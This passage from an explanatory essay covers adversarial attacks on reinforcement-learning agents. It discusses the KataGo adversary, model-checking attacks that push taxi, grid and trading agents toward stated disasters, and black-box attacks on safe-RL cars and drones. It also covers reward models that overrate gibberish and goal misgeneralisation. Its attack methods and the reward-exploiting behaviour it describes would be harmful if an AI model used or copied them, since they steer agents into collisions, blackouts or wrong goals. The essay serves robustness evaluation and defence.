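His main example is KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go. His group trained an opponent with less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, and it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. A later version of the opponent still won 76% when KataGo examined 10 million positions per move. An opponent trained from scratch could beat an unprotected KataGo decisively after 0.3% of KataGo's training time, but it needed 6% to beat a version hardened by further training. The defence made the attack require about 20 times as much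 training but didn't stop it.

These games count against the hope that such weaknesses will disappear as agents become more skilled. They are not evidence about false observations, because KataGo received the correct board position in every game.

Gleave also described how the training process itself can find a model's errors, without an attacker who has a motive or access to sensors. Developers often train one AI system to earn high marks from another, such as a reward model, which predicts how much people would like an answer. Training then favours whatever the reward model overrates. Gleave noted that reward models for text gave high marks to gibberish. Gilmer's question of why anyone would bother doesn't arise here, because the search for errors is part of the design. But this concerns systems that judge other systems, and the robots and Atari agents tested in this field don't judge other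 systems.

Gleave conceded that a system with good aims would not necessarily be dangerous just because someone could exploit it. He would count the problem as solved once nobody could practically exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe, even if attackers could still cause bounded losses. He guessed that there was a 20% chance of this happening before AI transforms the economy, a 45% chance of it happening afterwards and a 35% chance of it never happening. In a later interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Exploitable by Default*, he said that making attacks on Go programs very hard would be little reassurance about general-purpose systems, which people are giving access to more and more things.

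The two sides agree on more than it first seems, since neither treats a lower score as a danger in itself. The talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* takes a position that both could accept. Its example is an altered picture of a cat that a classifier labels "guacamole" with 99% confidence. The picture is no real threat, but it shows how easily someone can make a model fail in settings that do matter.

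Part of the remaining disagreement comes from the division between safety and security research. *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate* (2024) points out that NIST, the US standards institute, defines safety and security as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, and that academic research on the two has also developed somewhat separately, with safety researchers tending to focus on accidents. The random-noise result is more relevant to accidents, while the learned-adversary result is more relevant to attacks, if anyone could carry out such an attack.

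### Equal losses and unequal harm

Suppose two delivery robots each earn 100 points per trip when nobody attacks them. Under attack, robot A keeps stopping and earns 60 on every trip. Robot B completes 60% of its trips and earns 100 on each, but on the other 40% it hits someone at the start and earns nothing.

| | Natural return | Average return under attack | Probability of a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
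| Robot A | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| Robot B | 100 | 60 | 0.4 |

An evaluator who looks only at the return would rate the robots as equally robust. Subtracting 100 points for each collision would lower robot B's average to 20, but a robot that moves slowly and always earns 20 without touching anyone would then have the same average. The evaluator therefore needs to report collisions separately from the return.

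The attacker's objective also has to change from lowering the return to causing collisions. Suppose a different attack makes robot A hit someone on 10% of its trips, just before the end, when it has already earned 80 points. Its average return is 98. An adversary trained to lower the return will instead learn the attack that lowers it to 60, and the test will record no collisions. Counting collisions during a return-lowering attack therefore gives only a lower limit on how many an attacker could cause.

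An attack can even do harm while raising the return. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations*, studied agents trained to earn as much reward as possible while keeping a second total, the cost of safety violations, below a limit. They judge an attack $\nu$ on a policy $\pi$ by two numbers:

$$J_E = V_c^{\pi \circ \nu} - V_c^{\pi}, \qquad J_S = V_r^{\pi \circ \nu} - V_r^{\pi}$$

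$V_c$ is the expected total cost, $V_r$ is the expected return, and $\pi \circ \nu$ is the agent acting on the attacker's observations. If $J_E$ is positive, the attack causes more violations. If $J_S$ is zero or more, the attack cannot be detected by a drop in return.

One attack on safe reinforcement-learning agents maximises the agent's reward. The best safe policy earns the highest return possible within the cost limit, so any behaviour that earns more must exceed the limit. For example, a car might earn reward for speed and incur a cost when it gets too close to other cars. If the attacker makes the gap ahead look wider than it is, the car speeds up, which raises both its return and the risk of getting too close. The proof assumes that the policy is already the best safe one and that the perturbation set is large enough to raise its return. An agent that stays well inside the limit can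 earn more reward without exceeding it.

### Searching for a stated disaster

In *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies via Model Checking*, Gross, Simão and colleagues (2022) replaced the return with the probability of a specific event, computed by a model checker. A model checker is a program that works through every state a system can reach and computes how likely a given property is to hold. The property can specify the order of events, such as a taxi visiting the petrol station and then running out of fuel.

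To find the worst attack, Gross and colleagues run the agent on every permitted false observation in each reachable state and record which actions it might take. The model checker then picks the action in each state that makes the event most likely. For a bad state that the agent might eventually reach, the highest probability obeys

$$P_{max}(s) = \max_{\hat{s} \in B(s)} \sum_{s'} p(s'|s,\pi(\hat{s}))\,P_{max}(s')$$

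$P_{max}$ is 1 in the bad states and 0 in states from which no attack can lead to a bad state. The equation has the same form as the SA-MDP's equation for the worst-case return, with the probability of a disaster in place of the return.

They tested DQN agents in several small environments. The attacker could change only one number in the observation, by one or two units.

| Agent | Falsified number | Event | No attack | Worst attack |
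|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision avoidance | Position of one obstacle, by 1 | Collision within 100 steps | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Taxi | Fuel level, by 2 | Runs out of fuel with a passenger on board | 0 | 1.00 |
| Taxi | Marker for "done", by 1 | Drives around forever with a passenger on board | 0 | 0.44 |
| Power grid | Non-renewable production, by 1 | Blackout within 100 steps | 0.02 | 0.97 |
| Stock trading | Selling price, by 1 | Bankruptcy | 0 | 0.81 |

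(The paper prints 0.1 and 0.2 as the probabilities of a collision and a blackout without an attack. These must be misprints, at least for the blackout, because one attack supposedly raised its probability by 0.98. The increases given for the worst attacks fit 0.01 and 0.02.)

The taxi example shows why the choice of event matters. Applying FGSM to the whole observation made the taxi run out of fuel every time, but never with a passenger on board. A taxi can strand a passenger only if it can still pick one up, and the attack on the fuel reading left that ability intact.

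The method can also prove that an event won't happen. It proved that no permitted change to the "done" marker could make the taxi drive around forever without a passenger after its first job, which is a safety certificate for this agent and this marker.

Such proofs require a complete model of the environment and enough memory to store every state the agent might reach, so they are feasible only for small problems. Even for Freeway, Gross and colleagues had to use a simplified version with fewer pixels.

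They also tried to repair the taxi by training it for 5,000 more episodes under attacks on the "done" marker. The attack used in this training had succeeded 19% of the time before the repair and never succeeded afterwards. But the same kind of attack on any other number in the observation now succeeded every time. An evaluator who repeated only the original test would have concluded that the taxi was fixed.

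Fan and colleagues measured safety cost in larger simulated tasks with cars and drones, and gave their attacker much less information. The attacker never saw or queried the victim's network. It had 20 recorded episodes of safe driving or flying and its own copy of the task.

From these, the attacker trained three networks. The first learned to tell observations of the safe expert from those of a learner still in training, and the attacker used its score as a measure of danger. The second predicted the next observation. The third was the learner's policy, which the attacker used as a substitute for the victim. At each step, the attacker searched for a perturbation that would make the substitute choose an action leading to a high danger score, then applied that perturbation to the real victim's observation.

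In 12 of 15 combinations of task and budget, this attack caused more safety cost than every baseline with the same access. In 7 of those 12, it also beat attacks that used the victim's own estimates of reward and cost. The result weakens the objection that attackers need to know the network, but it doesn't answer the objection about access to the input, because the attacker still read every observation and could change every number in it.

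Fan and colleagues point out that even a direct measure of harm can mislead, because the total harm counted depends on how long the episode lasts. If a car drives too close to others in 20% of 300 steps, it commits 60 violations. An attack that raises the rate to 80% but ends the episode in a crash after 50 steps causes only 40 violations. Fan and colleagues therefore report the rate per step and how often episodes end early, along with the total.

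### Induced errors and wrong goals

All these tests examine what an agent does when its observations are false, so they can't show whether it pursues a harmful goal when its observations are accurate.

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new situation but use them to pursue the wrong goal. An agent might still avoid obstacles, for example, while heading for the wrong place. This can happen if something else always accompanied the reward during training and the agent learned to pursue that instead.

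*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) distinguishes goal misgeneralisation from capability misgeneralisation, in which the agent acts incompetently in the new situation. In one of its examples, an agent had learned to collect keys and open boxes with them. In the test, it skilfully collected many keys, although most were no longer useful. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new situation, which rules out agents that fail because the task is too hard for them.

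The taxi with the false fuel reading made an induced error, since it never stranded a passenger when the reading was correct. The key collector saw every key and box correctly, so correcting its observations would change nothing.

An agent steered by an attacker can behave like the key collector, because both competently pursue the wrong goal. But the steered agent's goal comes from the attacker and disappears when the perturbation stops.

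Robustness does not protect against a wrong goal. A certificate that no perturbation can change an agent's action can apply to a harmful action as well as a good one, so a key-collecting agent could have a perfect certification rate. Robust training might even make it pursue keys more reliably. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* similarly argues that an agent that predicts the world better can plan more competently towards the wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests that competently pursuing a wrong goal may be more dangerous than incompetence, because a capable agent can reach much worse states.

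To test whether an agent has learned the wrong goal, an evaluator has to change the environment itself and let the agent see it accurately, for instance by supplying far more keys than boxes. Perturbed observations give only hints about the goal. An agent that runs towards a key the attacker has added to its view is evidently seeking keys, but it would also do so if its goal were only to open boxes.

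### What a test report must state

A test can help assess danger only if its report states the perturbation budget in physical units, the attacker's access, how often the attack occurs, whether anyone could detect it, how random noise affects the agent, whether the attacker knows about any defence, and what harm results. The table applies these criteria to the ordinary Hopper agent in the 2021 tests.

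| What to state | The Hopper test |
|---|---|
| Budget in physical units | 0.075 on rescaled measurements, with no equivalent in degrees or metres |
| Access | The attacker reads the true state and the reward, changes all 11 measurements and practises on the agent |
| Frequency | Every step |
| Detectability | No detector tested |
| Random-noise baseline | 34% of the return lost, compared with 80% under attack |
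| Attacker who knows the defence | No defence to know about |
| Harm | Loss of return only |

Fan and colleagues set their budgets in the sensors' own units, so an engineer can compare them with a sensor's known accuracy. For each attack, they also list separately whether it needs the victim's gradients, its critics, queries to it, a safety specification, demonstrations or a copy of the task. This is more useful than calling an attack white-box or black-box.

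The frequency of attacks depends on both the share of time steps that the attacker perturbs and the share of episodes in which an attack is likely to happen. Researchers can set the share of time steps in a laboratory test, but the test can't measure how many episodes are likely to be attacked.

A test of a defence has to let the attacker adapt to it. Gilmer and colleagues suggest checking whether the defence appears to do better against an attacker with more knowledge or fewer restrictions than against a weaker one. If it does, it hasn't been tested properly, because the stronger attacker can always copy the weaker one.

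By these criteria, the Hopper result is good evidence of brittleness but very weak evidence of danger. The collision-avoidance result of Gross and colleagues comes closer to showing a danger, because the harm is specified and the allowed perturbation is easy to picture, an obstacle reported one cell from its true position. But the attacker in that test knew the agent's network and the exact rules of a small simulated grid, and could falsify the obstacle's position at every step.
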